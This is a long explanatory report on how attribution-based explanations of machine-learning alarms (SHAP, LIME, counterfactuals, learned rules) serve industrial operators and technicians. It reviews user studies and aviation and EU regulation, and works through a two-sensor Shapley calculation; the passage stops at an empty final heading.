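# Making explanations of automated decisions usable by operators and technicians

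## Who operators and technicians are, and what explanation tools give them

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from recorded data, not from rules a programmer wrote, and in most modern models the calculation from input to output is too long for anyone to follow by hand. Explanation tools therefore add information to the output, usually a ranking of the inputs that most influenced it. In factories, on railways and on wind farms, the people who receive this ranking are the operators who run the equipment and the technicians who repair it. They have to decide whether to believe the model, what is wrong with the machine and what to do next.

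Suppose a factory has a cooling-water pump with sensors for vibration, temperature, pressure, flow and motor current. A model trained on earlier breakdowns raises an alarm that the pump will probably fail within a day. Below the alarm, the screen shows the two inputs that contributed most to the prediction, vibration and temperature.

The person who built the model can do a lot with that list. They can check whether "temperature" means the temperature of the bearing housing or of the air in the pump hall. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk et al., 2023) describes a year of factory data in which certain faults happened only in winter. A model trained on such data can rely on the ambient temperature and then miss the same fault in summer. If hall temperature often ranks near the top of the pump's list, the developer can collect data on summer failures or drop the input,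 then retrain the model. In a subtler case from the same paper, a measurement kept rising as a component wore out, but in three of four models its score levelled off partway, which made no physical sense.

A technician who arrives at the pump with only the words "high vibration" has learned little. High vibration is a symptom, a measured sign of trouble, while the fault is the physical condition that causes it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes nearly the same situation in the work of industrial machinery mechanics, who must decide after detecting a vibration whether it comes from worn belts, weak motor bearings or some other problem. From "high vibration" alone, the technician can't tell which fault is present, where on the pump the readings are bad, how far they are from normal or whether the pump can safely run until the weekend. A technician who guesses wrong replaces a healthy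 component and, as Pashami and colleagues note, the failure still happens.

*Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025), for example, ranks the inputs of a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees. With the last 60 minutes of data, most of the high-ranking inputs came from flow, temperature and pressure. With 120 minutes, the lowest pressure in the window moved to the top. These rankings describe each model as a whole, not a single alarm, but they changed with the length of the window. A developer choosing a window can learn from that, but a technician who took "minimum pressure" as the place to start looking would be relying partly on someone's choice of window length.

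### Three roles and the decisions they meet

An operator supervises a running process or machine and decides how to respond to the system's outputs. A technician inspects, diagnoses and repairs equipment. A developer builds, trains or maintains the model. One person may fill two of these roles in a small plant, but larger sites separate them. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) describes control-room operators at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, as first responders. They take incoming alarms, run diagnostics, try to restore the machine, and consult machine experts when they can't make a repair themselves. Technicians there troubleshoot and maintain particular systems, often in the field, with their own software. According to the guide, designers should build shared displays around the operator and put everyone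 else's material in separate views.

Industrial alarm standards distinguish the two roles even more sharply. According to exida's *Alarm Management*, a consultancy's summary of ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, the standards define an alarm as a signal to the operator that calls for a timely response. A message meant to inform an engineer or maintenance technician is not an alarm. So the pump alarm goes first to the operator, who has to decide whether to stop the pump, switch to a standby or let it run. The technician usually gets it later as a maintenance job.

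In this report, "operator" always means the person at the controls. The EU's AI Act uses the word differently. Its definitions, on the European Commission's page *Article 3*, use "operator" as a collective term for companies and other parties such as providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

The automated decisions are of three kinds. Failure alarms, like the pump's, warn of a breakdown or estimate how much longer a component will last. Defect detection flags a bad part or product, often from a camera image. Recommended control actions propose a response, such as reducing speed or scheduling a repair earlier. Explanation research has hardly addressed recommended actions in maintenance. Pashami and colleagues looked for systems that plan maintenance with the help of explainable predictions and found none.

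Alarms themselves differ in what the model was built to determine. Anomaly detection establishes that readings are unusual. Fault detection establishes that the deviation is unacceptable, fault isolation finds the component, and fault identification estimates how bad the damage is. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 102 papers that applied explanation methods or readable models to maintenance, and anomaly detection was the most common task. An explanation of an anomaly score can at best show why the readings look unusual, but the technician's work starts two stages later, with finding the component responsible.

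### The forms an explanation takes

The pump's two words name the inputs with the highest scores in an attribution, which is a set of scores measuring how much each input contributed to one output of the model. SHAP and LIME are two widely used attribution methods, and SHAP was by far the most common method in the papers that Cummins and colleagues reviewed. A heatmap overlays scores of this kind, or anomaly scores, on an image. On a photograph of the pump's seal, it would colour the area that affected the model's output.

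A counterfactual explanation shows which input changes would have led to a different output. For example, the model would not have raised the alarm if the bearing had been ten degrees cooler. The change has to be possible in the real machine, but methods do not guarantee this by themselves. Pashami and colleagues describe a hypothetical fuel consumption model that advises a driver to keep the same speed and switch the engine off.

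Similar examples are past cases whose readings resemble the current one. For the pump, they might be records of earlier alarms and what technicians found when they opened the casing. A rule gives conditions and thresholds in if-then form. A written explanation describes the prediction and its attributions in prose, usually generated by a language model.

Any of these can come from a model that people can read directly or from a tool added afterwards. In a small decision tree, a person can trace the branches from the readings to the alarm. A linear model is also readable, because it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Large neural networks can't be read this way, so developers apply SHAP, LIME or a simpler stand-in model after training. Researchers call the results post hoc explanations. Simple models often predict less accurately on complex tasks, but a post hoc explanation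 can misdescribe the model. Pashami and colleagues see merit in both approaches and complain that maintenance research has too few honest comparisons of them. In the review by Cummins and colleagues, work on diagnosing faults leaned towards readable models, while work on predicting remaining life leaned towards post hoc explanation.

A system on the Porto metro monitors the units that supply compressed air to the trains, for the suspension among other things. A neural network learns to reproduce sensor readings from normal running, so a large gap between its reconstruction and the actual readings means that something is out of the ordinary, and the system raises an alarm when the gap passes a threshold. A second model runs alongside it and learns rules that predict the size of the gap from the same readings. Pashami and colleagues print some of these rules, including this one: if dig7 is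 above 2258, then 219.17. The last number is the predicted gap, which they treat as a sign of severity.

Anyone can follow the logic of that rule, but it doesn't name a fault. The researchers connect it to an oil leak on the compressor motor only in the surrounding text. Another of their rules has the condition "dig8 > 251". *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) gives the same thresholds and result, but with "Flowrate" in place of the code. That small change probably helps a technician more than a better algorithm would, though the rule still gives only a sensor reading, not the fault behind it. Because a separate model learned the rules, they describe the network's behaviour from outside, not the steps by which it reached its output.

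### A faulty pump or a wrong model

When people in a plant say that the pump alarm "needs fixing", they may mean that the equipment has a fault, such as a worn bearing, and needs repair, or that the model has made an error and needs correcting. A model error is a wrong output, such as an alarm for a sound pump or no alarm for a failing one.

Missed faults of that second sort can occur even when a model is built carefully. Pashami and colleagues compare engine temperatures across heavy vehicles. Under one set of operating conditions, a vehicle with a misaligned cylinder differs clearly from the healthy fleet. Under another, healthy vehicles produce almost exactly the same spread of temperatures as the faulty one, so a model that uses only those temperatures is unlikely to tell them apart.

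Model errors are also harder to notice than broken machines. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with practitioners and describe machine learning systems as failing silently, by making wrong decisions rather than crashing. Operators notice a seized pump because it stops the line, but they can't tell a false alarm from a true one until somebody checks the pump.

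Faults can also arise between the machine and the model, in the sensor or the data path. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) explains that when a reading looks wrong, an operator needs to know whether the process changed, the instrument is failing, or something corrupted the value on its way to the screen. Suppose the pump's temperature sensor has worked loose and reads too high. The model raises an alarm, and the attribution ranks temperature first. The attribution is accurate, since temperature did drive the output, but the alarm is wrong because the pump is healthy. Retraining the model would be the wrong remedy, because the sensor needs to be refitted.

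Software can help separate these causes, up to a point. Klymenko tested a set of fixed statistical detectors on 260 simulated incidents, and they identified the true cause in 234. They caught all 100 cases of corrupted data. Of the 26 incidents they got wrong, 20 involved failing instruments, such as a loose sensor.

The two repairs also fall to different people. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of current explanation research, point out that a developer may use an explanation to change a model's parameters or training data, while a domain expert may want to impose a safety limit but have no authority to retrain the model. Similarly, a technician can work on the pump but cannot change the model. An explanation can therefore be correct but useless to the person reading it. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that raises a component's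 predicted remaining life without raising its actual life. They call it useless at best as maintenance advice, and probably harmful, though a developer might learn something about the model from it.

### Why the tools began with developers

Explanations of automated decisions were first meant for a system's users, rather than its developers. MYCIN, an early expert system, advised physicians on diagnosis and treatment and could explain its reasoning to them. People had written its more than 600 rules by hand, so its explanations were already in terms that people used. Models that learn from data can be explained only in terms of their inputs, which developers know best.

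For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. They found that explanations of individual predictions went mostly to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models. Some loan officers and content moderators also received them, but none of the eight deployments listed in the paper involved industrial machinery. The interviews also revealed reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often conflicted with what domain experts knew, partly because models learn correlations that are not causal. An engineer may find such a conflict worth investigating, but an end user has no obvious way to resolve it. Some methods were too slow to run in real time, and realistic counterfactuals were hard to find. Many organisations also had no clear idea why they wanted explanations.

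Research habits have kept things this way. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a small sample. The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. The imbalance is still large. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) connects it to researchers relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation and treating the user as a technical peer.

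It is less certain how badly this serves maintenance staff. Pashami and colleagues write that explanations in their field have mostly amounted to feature importance, another name for attribution, and are "rarely helpful in practice". They have industrial experience, but they did not test this judgement on technicians. Their paper also describes a more favourable case at ArcelorMittal's rolling mills in Poland, where SHAP and counterfactual explanations helped to identify the measurements behind an abnormal state and find its root cause. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and about three quarters called them moderately or significantly helpful. But these respondents already knew the methods, and 44% of them reported difficulty explaining the results to end users.

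## What people on the job need an explanation to tell them

Of the 34 respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 (44.1%) had difficulty explaining results to end users, and the same number did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. Thirteen (38.2%) struggled to fit explanations into a workflow. Only four had run a user study, and the lack of testing with the intended users probably accounts for some of these difficulties. The sample is small, however, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

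Finding out what a technician would want to read below the pump alarm requires asking people who act on such outputs at work. Researchers have asked doctors, teachers, plant operators, maintenance supervisors and data scientists, but hardly ever technicians.

### From a piece of information to an action

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors and five computer science teachers what they would do with an explanation, in interviews that averaged 72 minutes. The doctors imagined using an AI system to help choose a drug dose for a patient whom other doctors were also treating. The teachers imagined placing students in courses. Both groups saw a realistic mock screen whose buttons did nothing, and thought aloud about what they would look at, what they expected each button to do and what they would do next. The method suits people who don't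 know the vocabulary of machine learning. For example, a doctor may never ask for "model variables" but can explain that they want to know whether the system considered contraindications.

The researchers sorted 737 quotations into 12 categories of information and 60 types of action. Thirteen types take place in the system, such as correcting a data entry, and 17 take place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The other 30 are changes in what a person believes, expects or intends, such as comparing the output with other knowledge or deciding whether to rely on it. When asked for an action, one doctor said they would trust the application more, and admitted that this was "not an active verb". Actions in this third group made up 2,190 of the 2,660 counted, about 82%.

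Diagnosis consists largely of changes in belief. A technician who learns that the pump's flow and motor current are normal can rule out some faults without touching a tool. Still, calling a belief an action stretches the word, and more trust in an output doesn't help when the output is wrong.

The table shows six of the twelve categories, with some of the actions that participants linked to them. The last column illustrates what the same information might be at the pump and is not a finding.

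| Information | What doctors and teachers would do with it | Possible counterpart at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| How this person's data led to the output | Recognise options, compare the output with their own knowledge, consult someone | The readings behind the alarm |
| How different inputs would change the output | Learn which outcomes are possible, change a decision | Whether the alarm would clear at a lower load |
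| Guidelines and other trusted sources | Check the output, ask a colleague | The manufacturer's vibration limits |
| Other users' decisions and reasons | Understand their choices, spot patterns across cases | What a colleague found after a similar alarm |
| How to get help, and how soon | Request support, consult someone, stop using the system | Whom to call about a suspected false alarm |
| Consequences for other people | Pass information on, help others understand it | Which production line stops with the pump |

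Participants mentioned trusted outside sources more often than any other category. Doctors wanted research papers and practice guidelines next to the recommendation, whether or not the model had used them. An attribution can't supply these sources, because it only divides an output among the model's own inputs. A technician who wants to know whether a vibration reading is acceptable for a particular type of pump has to get the limit from another source.

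Accuracy figures helped participants less than developers might hope. One teacher saw that the model was 95% accurate and wanted to know what happened to the other 5%, and whether those students would know how to correct the mistake. Several participants cared just as much about what would happen after a complaint. A doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within 20 minutes, and a teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to update after someone reported an error.

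In the interviews, participants used "the system" to mean the model, the explanation and the screen together. If a technician reports that "the system is wrong", the developer has to find out whether they mean the alarm, the ranking below it or a badly labelled chart.

Some of the catalogue may not apply to technicians. None of the 17 outside actions is an inspection or a repair. Most involve talking to someone, and the closest to a technician's work is collecting new data. A technician can often open the casing and look, whereas a teacher may learn only months later whether a placement was right. A good explanation for a technician would therefore have to include where to look. Mansi and colleagues also worked mainly with written information, whereas much of what maintenance staff see is charts and images. They call their findings formative, and all 14 participants described what they would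 do in an imagined case.

### What industrial users asked for

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* is a guidebook from EXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from May 2022 to April 2025, with 15 partners and eight use cases in industries such as power generation, mining, and pulp and paper. The researchers studied how operators worked, rewrote their needs as questions an operator might ask a model, and built dashboards to answer those questions. They went through three rounds of design. The guidebook summarises users' reactions without giving participant numbers, so it is unclear how many people each finding is based on.

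The project built a dashboard to explain unusual readings at a German power plant. It ranked the contributing sensors, showed what the signal should have looked like, retrieved similar past events and listed related alarms. The operators rated the sensor ranking most helpful because it would help a field operator find where something was wrong.

That result is a reason not to dismiss attribution altogether. In a power plant, a sensor's name also identifies a location, which may save somebody a long search. At the cooling-water pump, all the sensors are on one machine, so the same kind of ranking narrows the search much less. The usefulness of a ranking like "vibration, temperature" therefore depends partly on how much equipment the model covers.

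The operators also liked the comparison between the actual and the normal signal, which their existing systems lacked and they had to put together by hand. The related alarms saved them a search through the control system. Past events were most useful with the logbook entries attached, since these could suggest a solution. A technician at the pump would learn from an earlier alarm's numbers only that something similar had happened, but an entry such as "replaced coupling, vibration returned to normal" would give them a reason to check the coupling.

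Past cases come up in much of this research. Doctors wanted to know why colleagues had accepted or rejected a recommendation, and circuit board inspectors in the EXPLAIN Project wanted to see a compliant component beside the suspect one. The inspectors also needed to know which inspection criterion the board had failed, which part was responsible and where the defect was visible in the image. How a comparison is presented also matters. Some users of a dashboard for a mineral-processing plant were confused when the project's designers drew historical trends over current data.

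In these plants, operators think about how one process setting affects another, while attribution methods often pick up correlations. An operator who knows that closing a valve raises the pressure gets little help from a ranking that lists pressure as an explanation for the valve's position. The EXPLAIN Project recommends letting operators ask follow-up questions, which seems sensible, but answers based only on correlations still won't show what causes what.

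#### How sure the prediction is, and what follows from it

Operators and maintenance planners also need to know how far they can rely on a prediction. Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024), in *Development and usability evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS prototype*, tested this with nine maintenance experts from five Canadian mines. A computerised maintenance management system (CMMS) stores a site's work orders and schedules. Five of the experts were supervisors, and the others were a planner, an assistant specialist and two data managers, so this study also included nobody who does the repairs.

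In remote sessions, the participants planned a week of maintenance for the loaders of a fictitious mine. They did it once with fixed service intervals and once with predictions of how many engine-hours each loader had left. Afterwards they ranked four ways of presenting such a prediction:

1. the remaining engine-hours alone;
2. the hours with a measure of confidence;
3. the same in plain English, with a suggested action;
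4. all of this with a graph of the probable remaining life and a timeline for the service.

Six of the nine participants ranked the version with the graph first, although the researchers had expected the plain-English version to win. Some of the six did not fully understand the graph at first glance. The bare number came last. Two participants found the graph hard to understand and useless to them. That complaint came mostly from people in non-supervisory roles, who preferred the plain-English version. Two others thought that an expert did not need suggested actions. With nine participants, the difference between roles is based on only a few answers, but it is still a reason not to design explanations for supervisors and then give them to workshop staff.

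The EXPLAIN Project had a similar experience with its mineral-processing dashboard, where some users understood the uncertainty band around a forecast better than others. In its guidebook, the project still insists that forecasts be shown with their uncertainty. This can work if designers find a way to express uncertainty that the people on shift can understand.

The mining study measured preferences, so it does not show whether a fuller explanation would have improved decisions. Robatto Simard and colleagues did not score the schedules, and they wrote the predictions in advance to be reliable, so participants had no chance to catch a wrong one. Seven of the nine participants followed the suggestions without questioning them, yet participants tended to agree that they wished they had a good way to monitor the system's decisions.

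All four versions, as the researchers describe them, concern how long the loader will last, but none names the part that is wearing out. A supervisor can use that information for scheduling, but a mechanic would still have to start the diagnosis from scratch. Even for scheduling it was incomplete, as three participants found that it lacked information on staff, costs and the availability of materials.

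Costs and downtime also came up in *How to explain it to data scientists?*, for which Degen, Min and Nagaraja interviewed 12 Siemens data scientists twice between August 2024 and January 2025. The participants were developers, and they discussed an imaginary system that would build, deploy and maintain machine learning models with little human help. When a model began to perform badly, the system would look for the cause and propose a response.

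In the first round, the data scientists criticised diagrams of what such a system might explain. One wanted to see the repair cost, repair time, expected downtime and cost of doing nothing for each proposed response. Another wanted the information in causal order, from context to symptom, root cause and response. The researchers revised the diagrams to include both requests and concluded that an explanation should be organised as a causal story.

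The second round gives that conclusion less support than one might expect. The same 12 people chose which elements would help them with each of five purposes, such as understanding the reason for a proposal or comparing it with others, so each element could be chosen up to 60 times. They chose the ranked list of responses 41 times, the evidence from past cases 32 times, and the causal chain seven times. The chain may have seemed redundant because other boxes already contained most of its parts. But judging by these counts, if these developers had to give something up, they would probably keep the ranked list and the evidence from past cases.

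In this study, "repair" mainly means correcting a model. Degen and colleagues give the example of a performance score that drops on a factory computer every Monday morning. The cause may still be outside the model, such as new lighting or a faster conveyor belt. One participant pointed out that data scientists aren't experts in the application and should discuss the proposed response with someone who is. Another expected that staff would have to check the cause in person, at least with early versions of a model. So the developer also needs information about the plant. A technician at the pump would want to know the symptom, the suspected fault and the downtime, but would have little use for the model's training history.

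### How the available time changes the need

None of these studies varied how much time people had, but comparing the jobs gives a fairly consistent picture. It may explain why the mining supervisors wanted more information while the power plant operators wanted the dashboard hidden until they called it up. The supervisors were planning next week's work, whereas the operators watch several screens at once and a permanently displayed explanation would give them one more thing to watch.

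When the pump alarm sounds, the operator has to decide quickly whether to switch to the standby pump. They need to know whether the alarm is credible, how urgent it is and which other alarms belong to the same event. In the EXPLAIN Project, experienced staff wanted to check quickly that an alarm was meaningful, while less experienced operators needed guidance on how to respond. A long comparison with past breakdowns can come later, and the guidebook recommends such comparisons, along with exploring what-if scenarios, especially when time is not critical.

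Some processes are slow enough that an operator has time to study a forecast even during a shift. In a pulp mill's digester, which cooks wood chips into pulp, an adjustment may take several hours to show its effect. An explanation there has to help the operator before they act, because the results will reveal a mistaken belief only much later.

Once a technician reaches the pump, they need to know where the readings are abnormal and what people found on earlier occasions. A planner deciding whether to bring an overhaul forward needs to know the range of the pump's probable remaining life, whether parts and staff are available, and the cost of waiting. Nobody needs the explanation within seconds for a planned overhaul, so a graph that takes five minutes to understand may be worth the time.

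Correcting the model involves yet another timescale. According to the EXPLAIN Project, retraining a complex model can take hours or days, so an operator who marks an alarm as false at the start of a shift may get the same false alarm again before the shift ends. Anyone who asks for such feedback should tell operators when to expect a change. Otherwise, like the teacher with the semester-long wait, they may conclude that reporting errors is pointless.

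### How regulators write these needs down

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, includes timing in the definition of explainability in its machine learning guidance. Under this definition, people should get understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, at the right level of detail and "with appropriate timing". The definition appears in Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper (March 2024), which covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them under human oversight.

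EASA divides explainability by audience. Operational explainability is for end users at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Development and post-operational explainability is for the people who build a system, approve it, or analyse afterwards what it did. The agency lists different purposes for each:

| | Operational explainability | Development and post-operational explainability |
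|---|---|---|
| For whom | Flight crew, air traffic controllers and other end users | Developers, certification authorities, safety investigators, maintenance staff |
| Purposes | Help to build trust, anticipate the system's behaviour and understand its actions and decisions | Establish causal links between input and output, find the model's limits, errors and biases, support certification and accident investigation |

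The operational purposes are short and unspecific. "Build trust" is an awkward goal for a system that is sometimes wrong. EASA (2026) itself warned, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. Helping a pilot anticipate what the system will do is a better goal, because someone can test whether the pilot's expectation was correct.

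EASA groups maintenance staff with safety investigators, as people who analyse what an AI application did during operations and want a very detailed view of its inner workings. That fits an engineer investigating why an onboard system went wrong, but not an inspector looking at an X-ray of an aircraft part on which a model has marked possible damage, even though the concept paper includes damage detection in images among its use cases. The inspector uses the model's output to do a job, much as a controller does, and needs to know where the suspected damage is and how certain the model's finding is. A company that sorted its staff by job title could give the inspector an explanation meant for developers. It would do better to sort them by whether they are using the output or investigating the model.

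Issue 02 is not binding, and EASA describes its objectives as a first usable set rather than definitive guidance. The agency published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of comment. It extends the document to more AI techniques and to systems with more autonomy.

EASA is developing the formal rules separately. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still described the specifications as a proposal.

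With these specifications, EASA is responding to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight while the system is in use, and the people overseeing it must be able to interpret its output correctly, using the interpretation tools available. The EXPLAIN Project quotes an early wording of Article 13 that refers to "users", but the adopted text refers to "deployers", the organisations or persons that use a system under their own authority. A manufacturer could therefore give the information to the company that runs the pump, and the company would still have to get it to the technician in a usable form.

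Both articles set a result that the explanation should help to achieve, but neither prescribes a type of explanation, such as a sensor ranking or a heatmap. This leaves designers free to choose but gives them little to test against. Few designers seem to have had regulation in mind, since only three of the 34 respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues named compliance as a goal of their explanations.

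The duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to the EXPLAIN Project, many industrial uses that involve safety could count as high-risk, but a model that helps schedule the service of an ordinary cooling-water pump probably would not. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in phases. The text adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those that are safety components of certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone both dates, so the duties may begin later than the 2024 text states.

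## How attribution scores are computed and what they leave out

The pump alarm lists "vibration" and "temperature" because software ran the model several times, replacing some of the readings with normal ones, and recorded how much the predicted failure risk changed. SHAP turns those changes into one score per input. With only two sensors, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and it shows how easily a technician could misread the scores.

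### The Shapley formula

SHAP takes its rule from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this rule. The players are the model's inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output in this case and its output in some reference case. The score of input $i$ is

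$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs. $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is its size. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual readings and all the others have reference values. The square bracket is the change in output when input $i$ switches from its reference value to its actual reading. $\Sigma$ means the sum of the results for every possible group $S$. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

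The fraction is a weight: if the inputs switch from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in random order, it is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ have switched before $i$ does. The score $\phi_i$ is then the average change that input $i$ makes over all possible orders. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the version that uses a single set of readings as the reference Baseline Shapley. This version is the easiest to work through.

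### Two sensors by hand

Suppose the pump model predicts these failure risks:

| Vibration | Temperature | Predicted failure risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.10 |
| High | Normal | 0.30 |
| Normal | High | 0.20 |
| High | High | 0.60 |

The alarm went off with both readings high, and the reference is a pump with both normal. The two inputs can switch in only two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

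| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Temperature first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the score) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two scores add up to 0.50, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.60. Lundberg and Lee require this of every set of scores. They also require that a missing input get a score of zero, and that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. They proved that only Shapley's rule meets all three conditions.

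If temperature returns to normal while vibration stays high, the predicted risk falls by 0.30, from 0.60 to 0.30. If vibration returns to normal instead, the risk falls by 0.40, to 0.20. The attribution scores are smaller than these drops, at 0.20 for temperature and 0.30 for vibration. A technician may read a score as the amount the risk would fall if that reading returned to normal, and would then underestimate the change.

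The difference comes from how the two readings combine. High vibration alone adds 0.20 and high temperature alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.20 exists only while both are high. Shapley's rule gives half of it to each input, but returning either reading to normal removes all of it. A linear model has no such extra, so the score equals the effect of returning the input to its reference value. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns against this misreading and adds that the scores can't support statements about how a prediction would change if an input changed.

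The exact calculation needs the model's output for every group of inputs. Five sensors make 32 groups, but if a developer derives ten inputs from each sensor, the 50 inputs make more than a quadrillion. Software therefore usually works with a random sample of groups, so two runs on the same alarm can give somewhat different scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) names this sampling as one of three sources of variation, along with the reference data and the randomness in training the model. For models made of decision trees, such as random forests, a variant called TreeSHAP computes exact scores fairly fast without sampling groups.

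### LIME's straight-line approximation

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) instead relies on the idea that, near any one case, even a complicated model may behave roughly like a linear one, whose weights people can read. For the pump, software would create a few thousand altered copies of the current readings and run the model on each. It would then fit a linear model to the results, with copies closer to the actual readings counting for more. The explanation is the linear model's weights, usually only the few largest.

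LIME's scores depend on how similar an altered copy must be to the original input to count as close, and no setting is correct in general. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb and that its scores need not add up to the model's output. They also found a way to weight the copies so that the same kind of fit produces Shapley scores.

A straight line can also be a bad fit. If the pump model's predicted risk jumps at a certain temperature and the current reading is close to it, no linear model will fit well around that reading. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the misfit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. This seems worth doing, since the user can't tell from the weights alone whether the fit is good.

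### What the score is compared with

The hand calculation used a cool, smoothly running pump as its reference, or baseline. If the software instead compares the alarm with the same pump on a hot afternoon, when temperature is high but vibration is normal, the reference risk is 0.20. Temperature is the same in both cases, so it scores zero, and vibration scores 0.40. Temperature therefore drops out of the explanation, even though the pump and the model haven't changed. If the software averages over a set of past records, half of them cool and half warm, vibration scores 0.35 and temperature 0.10.

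Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices of baseline: all inputs at zero, the average of the data, samples from the training data, or a purpose-made reference such as a blurred copy of an image. Zero is convenient for programmers, but for raw pump readings it would represent a stopped pump in a freezing hall. A zero baseline makes more sense if the developer has rescaled the data so that zero is the average.

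*Shapley Values* uses a small example to show how much the choice of comparison data matters. A random forest gives a male penguin a low probability of being female. The scores were computed twice, against all the penguins in the data and against only those of the same species. Body weight emerged as the reason for the low probability only in the comparison within the species. A plant can likewise compare a pump with all its pumps or only with others of the same type.

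The most useful reference for a technician is probably the same pump when it was healthy and running under a similar load, because a technician would make that comparison anyway. The screen should show which reference was used. Developers may not have thought much about the choice. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 34 respondents had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 10 cited rigorous research behind it, and nine had struggled with unclear parameter choices.

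### Sensors that rise and fall together

The hand calculation used the model's output for high vibration and normal temperature, which was 0.30. But a badly worn bearing may both vibrate and heat up. If the training data contain hardly any pumps that vibrate strongly and stay cool, the 0.30 is little more than a guess, and it still goes into both scores. *Shapley Values* compares such unrealistic combinations of values to Frankenstein's monster.

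*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case of two inputs that always have the same value. It proves that, for a simple class of models, the SHAP scores then give no information about the model's outputs on real data beyond the prediction itself. This happens because the scores depend partly on combinations of inputs that never occur, where the model's outputs can be anything.

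The obvious remedy is to fill in the missing readings with values that normally occur alongside the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way and treated the inputs as independent only to simplify the computation. Researchers now call scores "conditional" if the substituted values depend on the known readings, and "interventional" if the values are substituted regardless of them. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two kinds of score agree only if the inputs are independent of each other.

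Conditional scores can give credit to an input the model does not use. Suppose the pump's vibration and temperature always rise together and nearly all past records are healthy, so the average risk is about 0.10. Because either high reading implies the other, knowing just one raises the expected output to 0.60, and each scores 0.25. If the model is replaced with one that uses only vibration and gives 0.60 when it is high, the conditional scores are still 0.25 each, even though temperature has no effect on the output.

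Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten inputs, but the model used only three. Conditional scores also gave credit to the seven unused inputs, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. A developer who wants to know whether the pump model relies on the temperature of the hall should therefore avoid conditional scores. The error matters less to the technician, since the temperature really is high, but the technician may still spend time checking a sensor that did not contribute to the alarm.

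Correlated sensors also make rankings unstable when a developer retrains the model. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, chance in the training process can decide which one the model uses more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to a single model, remain stable under retraining and put every pair of inputs in order. Rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two inputs are interchangeable, their order can reverse in up to half of all retrainings.

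These results describe the importance of inputs across a whole dataset, not the scores for one alarm, but a plant could easily have the same problem. After a routine retraining, temperature might move above vibration in the ranking on the screen, and a technician could mistake this for a change in the pump. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models, which shows interchangeable inputs as tied. A tie would probably help the technician more than an arbitrary order, because it is a reason to check both sensors.

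### Inputs that nobody can touch

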